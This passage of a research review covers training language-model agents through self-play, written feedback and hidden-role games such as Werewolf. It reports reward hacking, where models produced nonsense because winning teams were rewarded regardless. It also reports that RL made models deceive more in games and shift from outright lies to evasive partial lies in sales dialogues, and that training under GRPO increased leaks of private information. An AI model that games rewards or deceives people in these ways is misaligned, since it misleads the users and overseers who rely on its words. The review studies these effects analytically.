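| SPIRAL's three | With self-play | 36.2 | 18.4 | 51.0 | 33.5 |
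| GameSmith's | Imitation | 40.1 | 36.8 | 43.6 | 39.7 |
| GameSmith's | With self-play | 40.7 | 40.6 | 48.7 | 42.5 |

Even after this training, the better model lost more series than it won. Self-play generally had a small effect, except in negotiation, where it raised the first model's share from 32.7% to 51.0%. This is some of the best evidence that self-play can help a model deal with an unfamiliar opponent. However, an illegal move or an overlong reply counted as a loss, so part of the improvement may again come from following the rules better.

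### Adding a game of cooperation

Zero-sum games give a model no practice in helping anyone. MARSHAL adds a small version of Hanabi, a card game in which the players can see each other's cards but not their own. They take turns giving limited hints and playing cards in order, and both get a point for each card played correctly. A hint contains little information by itself, so the player receiving it has to work out why the partner gave it. If the partner points out the player's only red card, for example, the player may conclude that the card is safe to play.

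The training algorithm is a version of GRPO that, like SPIRAL, compares each player only with others in the same role. It also credits each turn only with the rewards earned on that turn or later. If a pair scores one point on each of its second, fourth and fifth turns, the first turn has a return of 3 and the fifth a return of 1. Ordinary GRPO would give every turn the same credit, including turns that came after most of the points.

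Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on Tic-Tac-Toe, Kuhn Poker and Mini Hanabi together. The model improved by 28.7% on Leduc Hold'em, a larger poker game, and by 22.9% on a harder version of Hanabi, though it had trained on neither. But in the Hanabi tests it played with a copy of itself, and two copies can share a convention for what a hint means that a new partner might not know. A model trained only on Tic-Tac-Toe scored 50.5 on Mini Hanabi, not far below the 55.6 of a model trained on Mini Hanabi.

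The tests in teams are more informative. Yuan and colleagues placed the model in two existing systems, one in which agents argue opposite sides before a judge and one, built with AutoGen, in which they cooperate. These are the average scores on seven sets of mathematics and science questions:

| Setting | Untrained | SPIRAL | MARSHAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 60.7 | 63.8 | 62.8 |
| Debate | 72.5 | 73.4 | 76.0 |
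| AutoGen | 79.1 | 80.1 | 82.2 |

SPIRAL helped more when the model worked alone, and MARSHAL helped more in both kinds of team. If MARSHAL had only improved general reasoning, we would expect it to help more when the model worked alone too. The comparison with a single agent is shaky, though, because the conditions probably differed in more than whether the model had a team. On one multiple-choice test, the untrained model scored 39.8% alone and 80.7% in the debate, which is too big a jump for discussion by itself to explain.

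It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from practising cooperation. In the cooperative AutoGen system, a model trained only on Hanabi and a model trained only on poker both scored 81.5.

Yuan and colleagues sorted the debates' failures into Cemri and colleagues' categories to see what had changed. Misalignment between agents fell by 11.5%, mostly because agents ignored one another or strayed from the task less often, and system design problems fell by about 7%. In one example they give, another agent answered a question but left out the word that ends the conversation, and the trained model took this as a sign that the agent was unsure. The model was inferring another agent's state of mind, but we can't tell from one chosen example how often it does this, or whether it did so before training.

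### One model in every part of a conversation

*One Model, All Roles* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) extended self-play from board and card games, which allow only a few moves, to conversations, where an agent can say anything. In its method, OMAR, the same model plays every participant, and the prompt gives each one a character and a goal. For simplicity, all participants speak at once and see each other's remarks in the next turn. Each participant receives a reward only at the end of the conversation.

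GRPO doesn't suit this arrangement because it needs separate attempts at the same task to compare, and a buyer and seller in one conversation don't provide them. OMAR therefore uses PPO, which has a second network that estimates the final reward from the conversation so far. Spreading one final reward directly over thousands of tokens gives very noisy updates, so OMAR assigns credit in two stages. It first treats each turn as a single step and calculates the turn's advantage from the network's estimates at the ends of turns. It then treats that advantage as a reward at the turn's last token and calculates advantages for the tokens within the turn. This way, a turn that damaged the negotiation can get a low advantage even if a later turn rescued the deal.

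Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B on about 3,200 SOTOPIA conversations, with GPT-5 scoring each participant on the seven usual measures. They then paired the trained model with the original in 100 conversations. The trained model improved moderately on the measures used as rewards and more on five traits that were never directly rewarded, most of all compromise-seeking, which means looking for middle ground when a goal can't be fully met. In one conversation, a seller wanted $2.00 a pound for apples and a buyer wanted to pay $1.50. The seller offered $1.80 with delivery for a bulk order. In another, a character who wanted fried chicken promised to go to a salad bar the next day.

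The rewards indirectly encouraged compromise, because they included a score for the relationship and partial credit for a goal partly achieved. A GPT-5 model also judged the final test, so it may have overrated the trained model, as the judge in SOTOPIA-π did. Every model scored near zero on financial benefit, the closest measure of who got the better deal. The results are decent evidence that self-play made the model more accommodating, but weaker evidence that it made the model a better bargainer.

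Jiang and colleagues then used a harder game, Werewolf, in which a few players secretly belong to a team of werewolves and the villagers vote each round on whom to eliminate. Everyone on the winning side received a reward of 1 and everyone on the losing side received 0, with a reduction for players eliminated early. The werewolves' win rate rose from about 55% to 72% when the trained model played as the werewolves.

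Werewolves that survived to the end posed convincingly as villagers in 59% of their interactions, compared with 35% for those eliminated earlier. Jiang and colleagues present this as a social skill that emerged from training, but they compare survivors with losers rather than the model before and after training. The comparison does suggest that deception helps in this game, so a reward for winning will tend to encourage it.

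### When bad turns earn good rewards

Werewolf also showed a weakness of rewarding only the result. One team always wins, however badly everyone plays, so a player on the winning team is rewarded even for writing nonsense. The models began to repeat the game's instructions, mix languages and copy other players' remarks. This is reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what the score was meant to measure.

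Jiang and colleagues added a filter in which GPT-5 checked that every turn sounded natural for a player, contained at least some reasoning, followed the format and avoided the common kinds of nonsense. They set the turn-level reward to zero for any turn that failed, so that it got no reward even if the model won by luck. They also began with SFT on good examples, including games by expert human players, and stopped training when too many turns failed the filter or the model's output became steadily more random.

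Training failed without these measures, and self-play has collapsed in other hidden-role games. In Tic-Tac-Toe, a program can reject an illegal move, and the rules supply all the feedback a learner needs. The rules of Werewolf don't define a sensible remark, so OMAR's training needed human transcripts and a stronger model to supply that judgement. It therefore lost much of the independence from outside supervision that had made self-play attractive.

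## The view that models can learn from feedback in words

In OMAR's Werewolf games, GPT-5 could detect a nonsensical remark, but the model being trained received only a reward of zero for it. A sentence could have explained what was wrong, and several groups have developed methods that use such written feedback.

The argument for feedback in words is that a score leaves out most of what a critic has noticed. If a buyer's agent offers $45 a chair and the seller's agent ends the talks, a judge model might score the conversation 3 out of 10. It could also write that the price was reasonable but the buyer never offered to collect the chairs before Friday. If the buyer's agent never offers early collection in any attempt, only the written feedback can show that it would have helped.

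*Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two reviews, one of a correct but redundant answer and one of a compact answer full of typos. Both reviews might become a score of 0.8, though the answers need different changes. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that criticism is also cheaper to collect than complete solutions for a model to imitate.

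### Passing criticism back through a team

The best-known method uses terms from neural network training. In that training, a gradient measures how the loss changes with each weight. If the loss is (*w* − 3)² and *w* is 5, the gradient is 2 × (5 − 3) = 4, so lowering *w* will lower the loss. Subtracting one-tenth of the gradient from *w* gives 4.6 and lowers the loss from 4 to 2.56. In a network with many layers, the backpropagation algorithm uses the chain rule of calculus to compute the gradients from the last layer back to the first.

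*TextGrad* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) replaces numerical feedback with written criticism. The program runs a chain of model calls and keeps every intermediate text. A model then evaluates the final result. Working backwards, a model reads each text, the later text it led to and the criticism of that later text, and writes how the earlier text should change. Finally, a model rewrites the prompts to address the criticism.

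Suppose two agents share the work of buying the chairs. An analyst reads the seller's messages and writes a summary, and a negotiator reads only the summary and makes an offer. The analyst's prompt asks for the seller's price, so the summary gives the price as $60 and omits the deadline. The negotiator offers $45, and the seller refuses. The backward pass might produce these criticisms:

| Text | Criticism |
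|---|---|
| The offer | Gives the seller no reason to accept a low price |
| The negotiator's prompt | Should ask for offers that include something besides money |
| The analyst's summary | Omits the Friday deadline, which the offer could have used |
| The analyst's prompt | Should ask for deadlines and other needs as well as the price |

TextGrad then rewrites the two prompts. In the next run, the summary mentions Friday, and the negotiator offers to send a truck on Thursday. Running and evaluating the chain took three model calls, criticism took four more, and rewriting the prompts took two.

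TextGrad can also improve a single answer, such as a program that fails its tests. In 2024 it raised GPT-4o's accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 51% to 55%. GPT-4o solved 23% of hard programming problems unaided, 31% with Reflexion, an earlier self-criticism method, and 36% with TextGrad.

None of this changes the model's weights, and it isn't fine-tuning in any of the four senses. Yuksekgonul and colleagues say "gradient" is a metaphor, but they also write of losses, optimisers and momentum. La Malfa and colleagues cite the method as a way to train models socially. The team's gains last only while it keeps the new prompts, and the same model with its old prompt negotiates no better than before. The method has the practical advantage of working on models whose weights are secret.

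*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, separates feedback that improves an answer while the model is in use from feedback that changes the weights and so affects all later behaviour. A rewritten prompt falls between the two because it lasts but applies to only one task.

### Finding the agent to correct

TextGrad has its own credit assignment problem. It can criticise every agent after a failure, but this takes a lot of computation and may lead it to rewrite prompts that were fine. It also criticises each text separately from what the other agents contributed. In calculus, if a result is *u* × *v*, the effect of changing *v* depends on *u*. Similarly, if a second analyst had already told the negotiator about Friday, the first analyst's omission wouldn't have mattered. *How to Correctly Do Semantic Backpropagation on Language-based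 Agentic Systems* (Wang, Alyahya and colleagues, 2024) added the neighbouring texts to the backward pass and got better results than TextGrad on two sets of reasoning problems.

*AgentGrad* (Chu, Seo and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that locates the fault by experiment. After a failure, the program adds a hint to the last agent's prompt and runs that agent again. The hint comes from the correct answer or from requirements that the answer must meet. If the result is still wrong, the program tries the hint on the previous agent, and so on back to the first. When a hint works, a model compares that agent's output with and without it and writes a criticism of the agent's prompt.

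A model then groups similar criticisms. In a task about protecting private information, for example, several complaints about revealed names and places become one general rule, while a complaint about refusing too often goes into a different group. The program keeps a new prompt only if it does better on the failures in its group and then on a separate validation set.

Chu and colleagues compared this with TextGrad and with GEPA, which combines written reflection on failures with an evolutionary search for prompts. These are the results with GPT-5-mini on HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from several documents, and PUPA, the privacy task, with averages over five tests:

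| Method | HotpotQA | PUPA | Average gain | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompts | 46.3 | 84.7 | – | – |
| TextGrad | 67.9 | 89.7 | 6.3 | $96.82 |
| GEPA | 68.3 | 91.9 | 9.2 | $34.73 |
| AgentGrad | 73.9 | 95.2 | 11.8 | $27.14 |

On two of the five tests, TextGrad scored exactly the same as the original prompts, presumably because none of its rewrites did well enough to keep. Choosing the right agent accounted for 1.4 of the 6.0 points by which AgentGrad beat a basic version of itself on HotpotQA, and 3.8 of the 9.4 points on PUPA. The rest came from the comparison of outputs and the grouping.

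Hints to one agent at a time fixed 186 of 244 failures, and hints to all the agents at once fixed only four more. So correcting a single agent is usually enough, but that agent may not be the one that made the mistake, because the last agent gets the hint first and the hint may contain the answer. In the chair example, a hint about Thursday collection would let the negotiator succeed, and AgentGrad would rewrite the negotiator's prompt even though the analyst had left out the deadline. Chu and colleagues say they are looking for an agent whose correction would be sufficient, not the one responsible.

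The program also has to identify when a discussion of several rounds went wrong. In *Unifying Temporal and Structural Credit Assignment in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Prompt Optimization* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), an aggregator summarises each round. A judge model scores every agent's contributions, both separately and in light of what the others wrote, and the two lowest-scoring agents get new prompts. The program then counts a failure against a round's aggregator only if the summary was wrong and at least one agent had been right.

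Li and colleagues tested three small models on four multiple-choice tests, with two ways of organising the discussion. Accuracy rose in 20 of the 24 combinations and fell in four, though they describe the gains as consistent. In 18 of the 24, the method beat a prompt search that assigned no blame. Some of the gains may have little to do with teamwork. Gemma-7B began at 11.5% on GPQA, where guessing would get 25%, probably because the program marked any reply without a recognisable letter as wrong. Prompting the agents only to state their choice clearly would have raised that score.

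### Whether textual gradients behave like gradients

If a network trains on wrong labels, its gradients push it towards wrong answers. In *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether criticism based on wrong answers has the same effect when optimising prompts. They optimised prompts for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on science questions, logic puzzles about liars, and arithmetic with invented operations. In some runs they gave the critic false answers, such as the next option along in a multiple-choice question.

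The false answers did not significantly lower accuracy on any of the three sets. Removing the answers did, but only on the liar puzzles. Melcer and colleagues think that the rewritten prompts mostly contain general advice, such as to reason step by step, to avoid concluding "unknown", or to finish within the length limit. A critic can come up with that advice even when given a wrong answer. One of TextGrad's successes fits this explanation. Accuracy on simple adding-up questions rose from 77.8% to 91.9% once the prompt included an instruction to list each item with its quantity and then sum the quantities.

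They also replaced the chain of criticisms with a single request to improve the prompt. The chain did significantly better on the liar puzzles and made no significant difference elsewhere. With 30 runs for each basic setting, the experiment had about a 79% chance of detecting a large effect, so it could have missed a smaller one. It also tested only one model with one prompt. Passing criticism backwards might matter more in a team, where a mistake can start several steps before the result.

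A small enough step against a real gradient is also guaranteed to lower the loss, but nobody has defined a small step for a rewrite, and nothing guarantees that the new prompt is better. Wang and colleagues found it essential to test each new prompt on held-out questions and discard it if it did worse. The method is better understood as a search in which a model makes informed guesses and test results determine which ones to keep.

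### Learning which answers earn praise

Changing a model's weights in response to criticism requires turning the criticism into a training signal. Luo and colleagues introduced the feedback-conditional policy, which does this with ordinary next-token prediction. The model answers a question and a critic comments on the answer. Each training example puts the comment first, then the question, then the answer, so the model learns which answers go with which comments. To get a good answer later, the user starts the prompt with a favourable comment.

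In symbols, for a question *x*, an answer *o* and a comment *c*, the model learns to approximate

$$\pi(o \mid x, c) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(o \mid x)\; p(c \mid x, o)$$

where π<sub>ref</sub> is the original model's probability of giving the answer and *p* is the probability that the critic would respond to it with that comment. Suppose the original model is right 40% of the time, and the critic praises 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Praise then follows a right answer in 0.36 of all cases and a wrong one in 0.06, so an answer given on the condition of praise is right 0.36/0.42, or 86%, of the time.

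The experiments used Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics, with GPT-5-nano as the critic. This first stage raised average accuracy on five tests from 27.0% to 28.8%, less than the 30.4% from imitating correct answers. In a second stage, the model answered with a favourable comment in its prompt, the critic wrote a fresh comment on the answer, and the model trained on the answer paired with the fresh comment. The model thus learned to associate poor answers with criticism instead of praise. This stage raised accuracy to 38.7%, compared with 38.4% for GRPO using numerical scores from the same critic.

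The model had evidently learned to use the comments. On MATH500 it scored 68.5% after a favourable comment and 17.1% after a harsh one, while an ordinary instruction-tuned model scored between 76% and 78% whatever the comment. But training with comments only matched training with scores here, and the method still used some scores. Luo and colleagues chose one right and one wrong answer to each question for the first stage, and used the critic's numerical scores to decide which comments counted as favourable.

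### Training on the revised answer

Another approach is to have the model revise its answer, then train it to give the revised answer on the first try. Song and colleagues found that ordinary RL on drafts and revisions together improved the revisions but hardly changed the drafts. The model was learning to respond to criticism, which helps little when there is none to respond to.

Their solution, self-distillation, removes the draft and the criticism from the prompt and trains the model to produce the revision in reply to the original question. Suppose one of four drafts is right and all four revisions are right. If the algorithm compared the revisions only with one another, every advantage would be zero, even though the criticism had helped. Song and colleagues subtract the drafts' average reward instead, so each revision has an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75.

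The revisions are also a biased sample, because the model wrote them with the criticism in its context. The standard correction multiplies each update by the ratio of the revision's probability without the criticism to its probability with it. Over a long answer, this ratio can become extreme. If each of 500 tokens is 1% less likely without the criticism, the ratio is 0.99<sup>500</sup>, or about 0.007. Song and colleagues got better results by omitting the correction and accepting some bias. Their method beat GRPO on reasoning puzzles, competition mathematics and creative writing.

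*Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar idea to social tasks. In its method, DITTO, a judge model scores each draft and writes what was wrong with it. The model being trained then writes a revision, which also gets a score. GRPO puts the drafts and revisions in one group, so even if every revision is right, they all get positive advantages as long as some drafts were wrong. The update treats both drafts and revisions as replies to the original prompt. A second update trains the model to write better revisions when it can see the criticism. Without that update, the revisions' lead over the drafts grew at first and then shrank.

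Sun and colleagues trained a Qwen3 model with 8 billion weights on ten tasks that involve simulating people. The results below include three tests of theory of mind. HiToM asks about beliefs concerning other people's beliefs, and the other two appeared earlier:

| Test | Untrained | GRPO | DITTO | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FANToM | 78.0 | 94.0 | 95.0 | 90.0 |
| HiToM | 58.0 | 77.0 | 78.0 | 70.0 |
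| ParaToMi | 68.0 | 82.0 | 93.0 | 88.0 |
| Sotopia-Hard | 27.7 | 42.3 | 47.0 | 30.0 |
| All ten tasks | 53.3 | 67.8 | 72.6 | 66.3 |

Plain GRPO produced 14.5 of the 19.3 points gained on average, and written feedback added the other 4.8. Sun and colleagues generally tested on 100 examples per task, so a one-point lead on FANToM may come from a single question. DITTO did worse than GRPO at playing characters from novels and at imitating students' mistakes.

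Written feedback helped most clearly with keeping secrets. On Sotopia, GRPO made the model increasingly likely to reveal private information during training, while DITTO largely prevented this. Sun and colleagues explain that a single score combines all the judge's concerns, so a leak may barely affect it, whereas the judge can mention the leak directly in a written criticism.

### Scoring every remark

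Numbers can carry more information if there are more of them. Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *SOTOPIA-RL*, kept the detailed judgement of a critic but reduced it to scores for individual remarks. GPT-4o reads a finished conversation and estimates how much each remark contributed to the agent's goal, on a scale from 0 to 1. The reward for the remark at turn *t* is

$$r_t = G \cdot A_t$$

where *G* is the goal score for the whole conversation and *A*<sub>*t*</sub> is the estimated contribution. Suppose a conversation scores 8. Asking when the warehouse must be empty might have a contribution of 1 and earn a reward of 8, while a greeting with a contribution of 0.25 earns 2. If the talks later fail and the conversation scores 2, the same question earns only 2.

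GPT-4o also scores each remark's effect on the relationship and on what the agent learned, and the program averages the three. Yu and colleagues train a separate reward model to predict these scores from the conversation up to that point, since the ending isn't available while the agent is speaking. The agent, a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights, first imitates GPT-4o's conversations and then trains with GRPO on one remark at a time. These are its goal scores on SOTOPIA's hard tasks, with the imitation-trained model as its partner:

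| Training | Goal score |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 6.76 |
| RL, same reward for every remark | 5.61 |
| RL, one remark gets all the reward | 6.64 |
| RL, a separate goal reward for each remark | 7.21 |
| RL, with relationship and knowledge rewards added | 7.81 |

Giving every remark the conversation's overall score made the agent worse than training by imitation alone did, while scoring each remark separately made it better. With GPT-4o as the partner, the fully trained agent scored 7.17 and GPT-4o itself scored 6.97. This weakens the case for feedback in words. Much of what a single score leaves out is where the conversation went right or wrong, and separate scores can supply that, although they can't provide a remark that the agent never tried.

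### Mistaken critics and generous judges

Both kinds of feedback depend on the critic. Yu and colleagues had people rate the trained agents as well, and the two sets of goal scores differ a good deal:

| Agent | GPT-4o as judge | Human raters |
|---|---|---|
| SOTOPIA-π | 6.84 | 5.41 |
| RL, goal reward only | 7.21 | 5.80 |
| RL, all three rewards | 7.81 | 5.89 |

The relationship and knowledge rewards added 0.60 points by GPT-4o's scores but 0.09 by the human ratings. Yu and colleagues found that the gains held up with five different partners and five different judge models, and concluded that the agent was not gaming its reward. This rules out a trick that works on only one judge, but language models may all tend to give warm and inquisitive conversation high scores. The human ratings support an improvement over SOTOPIA-π about half as large as the one in GPT-4o's scores. GPT-4o was better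 at ranking conversations than at scoring them, as its scores for the fully trained agent correlated with the human ratings at 0.87.

Written feedback is open to the same problem. When the favourable comments in Luo and colleagues' prompts included praise for being concise, the model wrote shorter answers, the critic praised their brevity, and the next round of training shortened them further. This made training unstable until the researchers removed comments about length. For DITTO, GPT-5-nano supplied the criticism during training and also judged the Sotopia test, so part of the 47.0 may reflect that model's preferences.

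Critics can also be wrong. In the earlier example, an answer the critic praised had an 86% chance of being right. If the critic praised 60% of wrong answers instead of 10%, that chance would fall to 50%. Tayal and colleagues warn that models trained on full criticisms may learn to follow them indiscriminately, and that a model criticising its own work tends to miss the errors it was inclined to make. Separately trained critics generally do better. Tayal and colleagues also note that no theory yet establishes when written feedback speeds up learning or improves its results.

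When a model has to compete, the honesty of feedback matters as well as its accuracy. Luo and colleagues' method assumes that the feedback isn't deceptive, which is reasonable when the developer has chosen the critic. But a seller's agent that calls a $45 offer an insult is also giving feedback in words, and it gains if the buyer believes it. A model that has learned to accept criticism might raise its offer in response. None of these methods trains a model to consider what a critic stands to gain.

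### What a critic can teach about a partner

A judge's written feedback can direct a model's attention to what its partner wants. In one of DITTO's training scenarios, the model plays a seller who needs at least $17.30, and a buyer called Samuel offers $14 and later $16. Early in training, the judge criticized the model for repeatedly dismissing Samuel and never looking for an arrangement he could accept. About 100 steps later, the model was proposing complicated bonus schemes, and the judge criticized it for not finding out whether Samuel objected to the price, to the complexity or to trusting the seller. The model had made limited use of the feedback in this example, as its goal score had risen from 1 to 3 out of 10 and there was still no sale.

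DITTO's scores on theory of mind are weaker evidence than they look. On two of the three tests, GRPO did almost as well without written feedback, and both models had trained on similar stories. The test questions are also about characters in a text, who don't respond to anything the model does.

A second method from Song and colleagues comes closer to anticipation by training the model to predict the critic's comment on its answer. The model can then use these predictions to revise answers when no critic is present. The critic is another agent, but it only judges answers against a standard and has no goal that conflicts with the model's. The experiments did not include negotiation.

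In the most relevant experiment, SOTOPIA-RL trained one agent on scores from a judge that had read the whole conversation, and another on scores from a judge that had seen only what came before each remark. The first agent reached a goal score of 7.81 and the second 6.69, slightly below the 6.76 from imitation alone. To predict the first judge's scores, the reward model had to learn which remarks tend to lead to a good response later, and the agent could benefit from this without seeing the response itself. However, the first judge could also see whether the agent had achieved its goal, so the advantage may have come from that instead. A third judge that saw only the partner's next reply could help separate the two explanations.

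## Whether imitation is enough and whether partners must learn too

Hidden-role games are a good test of both questions. Some players secretly belong to one side, the others have to identify them, and everyone argues in ordinary language before voting. To win, a player has to work out what the others know, decide whom to trust, and persuade people. The hidden players have to do this while lying about who they are. The rules determine who won, so unlike SOTOPIA's scores, the result doesn't depend on a judge model's ratings.

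### How Werewolves works

In a six-player version of Werewolves, two players are werewolves and know each other's roles. The other four are villagers and know only their own. Each night the werewolves choose somebody to kill. One villager, the Seer, learns whether a player of their choice is a werewolf. Another, the Witch, can save one victim and poison one player per game. Each day every living player speaks once, then they all vote at once, and the player with the most votes dies. The villagers win when both werewolves are dead, and the werewolves win when they equal or outnumber the villagers.

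The Seer's knowledge is useless until the Seer shares it and the others believe it. But a Seer who speaks up becomes an obvious target the next night, and a werewolf can also claim to be the Seer.

Small models play Werewolf badly. He, Zhou and Sap (2026) had ten models play one another in *SocialGym*, a collection of 22 social games. As villagers, GPT-5-mini cast 77% of its votes for a werewolf and Qwen3-1.7B cast 16%, compared with 43% for random voting. They also tried to improve play through the prompt alone. GPT-5-mini played ten games against itself, wrote a strategy playbook from the records, and read the playbook before later games. Its win rate as the werewolves rose from 37% to 67%, but the same procedure changed little in two other games. GPT-5-mini also wrote a playbook from the rules, without playing. In it, the model advised villagers to cast trial votes to see who would defend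 the target, and their win rate fell from 63% to 40%.

### Imitation first, then reinforcement learning

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, trained Qwen3-4B with imitation and then RL, and tested it after each stage. The training games were Werewolves and two word games, Undercover and Insider. In Undercover, four players share a secret word and two hidden players have a related one. In Insider, the group tries to guess a word by asking yes-or-no questions, and one player secretly knows it. They held out three other hidden-role games, Spyfall, Resistance and Chameleon, for testing.

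For the imitation stage, they collected games played by GPT-5-mini, GPT-4o and Gemma-3-27B, and fine-tuned Qwen on the winners' turns from 292 of those games. For the RL stage, they used GRPO with a positive reward for a win, a negative reward for a loss, and a penalty for replies that the program couldn't parse. They used no judge model. The learner held one seat, frozen copies of the SFT model filled the other seats on its team, and Gemma played the opposing team. Each update used 36 deals. The program played each deal eight times with the same roles and seating, so it compared each game with seven others that started the same way.

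In the tests, each model controlled a whole team against Gemma, over 360 games of the kinds used in training and 360 of the held-out kinds:

| Model | Training games won | Held-out games won |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 33.3% | 38.6% |
| Untrained, with a playbook | 41.7% | 42.8% |
| After SFT | 56.7% | 39.7% |
| After SFT and 180 RL updates | 81.1% | 54.4% |
| GPT-4o | 58.1% | 57.8% |
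| GPT-5-mini | 64.4% | 56.1% |

Prompting worked best with playbooks. GPT-5 wrote one for each game after reading records of the untrained model's play. Even so, the improvement on the held-out games could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.15).

Imitation brought the small model roughly level with GPT-4o, one of its teachers, on the games it had practised, but made no measurable difference on the three held-out games. RL then took it well past both GPT models on the training games and closed most of the gap to them on the held-out ones. This is good evidence that this much imitation isn't enough, but the RL stage also had far more experience. Each of its 180 updates used 288 games, about as many as the whole imitation set. Model size matters too. For Qwen3-1.7B, imitation raised the held-out win rate from 19.7% to 32.5%, and RL added only 4.2 points. For Qwen3-32B, imitation added 2.5 points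 and RL added 7.3.

The improvement on the training games is reliable. A second run of the same recipe reached 81.4%, and ten runs with half as many games per update averaged 75.0% after 240 updates. The held-out results are less reliable. The second run reached 51.4% after 60 updates, then fell to 38.1% by the 180th, slightly below its starting score. The ten smaller runs finished between 40.6% and 50.8%, averaging 45.8%. He and colleagues also chose the 180-update version of the main run because it did best on the held-out games, so its 54.4% is probably too high. A gain of about 6 points over SFT, as in the smaller runs, seems a safer estimate than 15.

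### What better examples can do

The examples in that experiment showed what other models said and did in games they won. *Multi-agent KTO* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used much richer examples for a nine-player version of Werewolf. Seventeen experienced players recorded 331 games and wrote down the reasons for their night actions, speeches and votes. The training set also explained the game's jargon and included strategy guides that good players had posted online.

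After supervised fine-tuning on this material, Qwen2.5-72B won 60% of its games against GPT-4o. It averaged 54.6% against a range of models, compared with 49.6% for GPT-4o. Human opponents asked which players were machines identified it correctly only 53.0% of the time, compared with 76.6% for GPT-4o. So imitating skilled people can produce a strong and convincing player.

Ye and colleagues found that imitation alone produced models with rigid strategies. A model might cope well when two players claimed to be the Seer but badly when only one or more than three did. They therefore had the model play against a varied pool of others, labelled its individual outputs as desirable or unacceptable, and trained it to favour the desirable ones. This raised the average win rate to 61.0%. The resulting model, MaKTO, also won 12 of 20 games against teams of people who had each played more than 1,000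 games, though 20 games are too few to show that it was the better side.

### One learning seat, a learning team or self-play

He and colleagues also varied who was learning. In whole-team training, the same changing weights play every seat on one team, so the learner's teammates change along with it. In self-play, the opponents change as well. All three versions began from the same SFT model:

| Who learns | Early win rate, training games | Later win rate, training games | Held-out games |
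|---|---|---|---|
| One seat | 68.1% (40 updates) | 81.1% (180 updates) | 54.4% (180 updates) |
| Whole team | 67.5% (60 updates) | 80.3% (180 updates) | 46.7% (120 updates) |
| Both teams | 68.6% (40 updates) | Collapsed near update 90 | 42.8% (40 updates) |

At first, self-play did as well against Gemma as the other methods, even though the self-play model hadn't met Gemma during RL. Then training collapsed, with replies running on until they hit the length limit, and restarting the run didn't help. Jiang and colleagues got self-play to work in their version of Werewolf, but only with a filter for nonsensical turns and a rule for stopping early. They also used PPO instead of GRPO. The paper by He and colleagues describes no such filter, so the collapse may reflect the lack of safeguards more than a problem with self-play in general.

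They conclude that a single learning seat gives the strongest and most stable gains. The evidence for stability is good, since all twelve single-seat runs finished without collapsing. The evidence for better results on held-out games is weaker. The single-seat model after 180 updates beat the whole-team model after 120 by more than chance differences between deals would explain (*p* = 0.006). However, that test uses the single-seat run at its best point and does not account for differences between training runs. The whole-team model's 46.7% is slightly above the average of the ten lighter single-seat runs and well above the second full run's final 38.1%.

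Training with teammates that were also learning brought no visible advantage in this comparison. The two methods tied on the training games, even though the test, if anything, favoured whole-team training. The test teams consisted of identical copies, as in whole-team training, whereas the single-seat learner had only trained beside an older, frozen version of itself.

### Block votes, copied speeches and safer lies

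The trained model won largely because its villagers, and their equivalents in other games, voted together for the right person. In the training games, the share of the majority side's votes that went to a hidden player rose from 41% before training to 63% after SFT and 82% after RL. In the held-out games, it rose from 38% to 47% and then 64%. After RL, seers announced what they had learned in 63% of their speeches, up from 35% after SFT. On the first day of Werewolves, all the villagers voted together for a werewolf in 37 of 60 games, compared with 15 after SFT, and they won 36 of those 37 games.

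Some of this coordination was crude. After 120 updates, 52% of the model's speeches were near-copies of earlier ones, compared with 19% after SFT. In one game, the Seer complained that Kathleen and Laura were pushing for Shirley to be targeted. The other three villagers repeated the accusation word for word, including Shirley, who referred to herself by name. All four then voted out Kathleen, who was a werewolf. Repeating a speech is a reasonable way to signal a vote, but a werewolf can do it as easily as a villager. The hidden players learned to copy their opponents, doing so in up to 45% of their speeches. In one game of Chameleon, the hidden player repeated a citizen's clue and accusation, and the group voted out an innocent player.

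RL also changed how the hidden players deceived. They accused a player they knew to be innocent in 22% of their speeches after SFT, 34% after 180 RL updates and 40% after 240. Meanwhile, statements they knew to be false fell from 13% to 8% and then 7%. This count leaves out Undercover, where the hidden players copy the other side's descriptions. The record of the game can't refute a suspicion the way it can expose a false statement of fact.

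He and colleagues saw a similar change outside the games when they tested their models on AI-LieDar, where an assistant has a reason to hide something, such as a faulty zipper on a product it is selling. Outright lies fell from 47% of dialogues after SFT to 31% after 240 RL updates, while partial lies, such as evasions and omissions, rose from 27% to 45%. The share of truthful answers hardly changed, so the model had mostly shifted from outright lies to partial ones.

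These lies also seem to have been fitted to one opponent, Gemma. Against Gemma, the hidden side's win rate rose from 51.9% after SFT to 74.4% after RL. Against Qwen3.8-27B, which took no part in training, it was 37.5% both before and after RL. The majority side improved by about the same amount against both opponents, reaching 57.2% against Qwen3.8, so finding liars carried over to a new opponent much better than lying did. Liu and colleagues worried about the same kind of overfitting to the fixed opponents in SPIRAL.

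### What happened after 180 updates

Another 60 updates, from 180 to 240, raised the win rate on the training games from 81.1% to 85.6% but lowered it on the held-out games from 54.4% to 44.7%. Most of the drop was in hidden-role games. In Resistance, players go on missions, and a hidden spy can make a mission fail by secretly playing a fail card. After 180 updates, the spies played it 98% of the time and won 52 of 60 games, but after 240 they played it 60% of the time and won 27.

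In Chameleon, a hidden player whom the others have caught can still win by naming the secret word. The model trained for 180 updates did so in 92% of cases, and the model trained for 240 updates did so in 37%. In one game the later model wrote that it needed to eat some cheese, then guessed "moo", its own clue. Its speeches in the training games had also become formulaic, and 18% of them reused a template from another deal.

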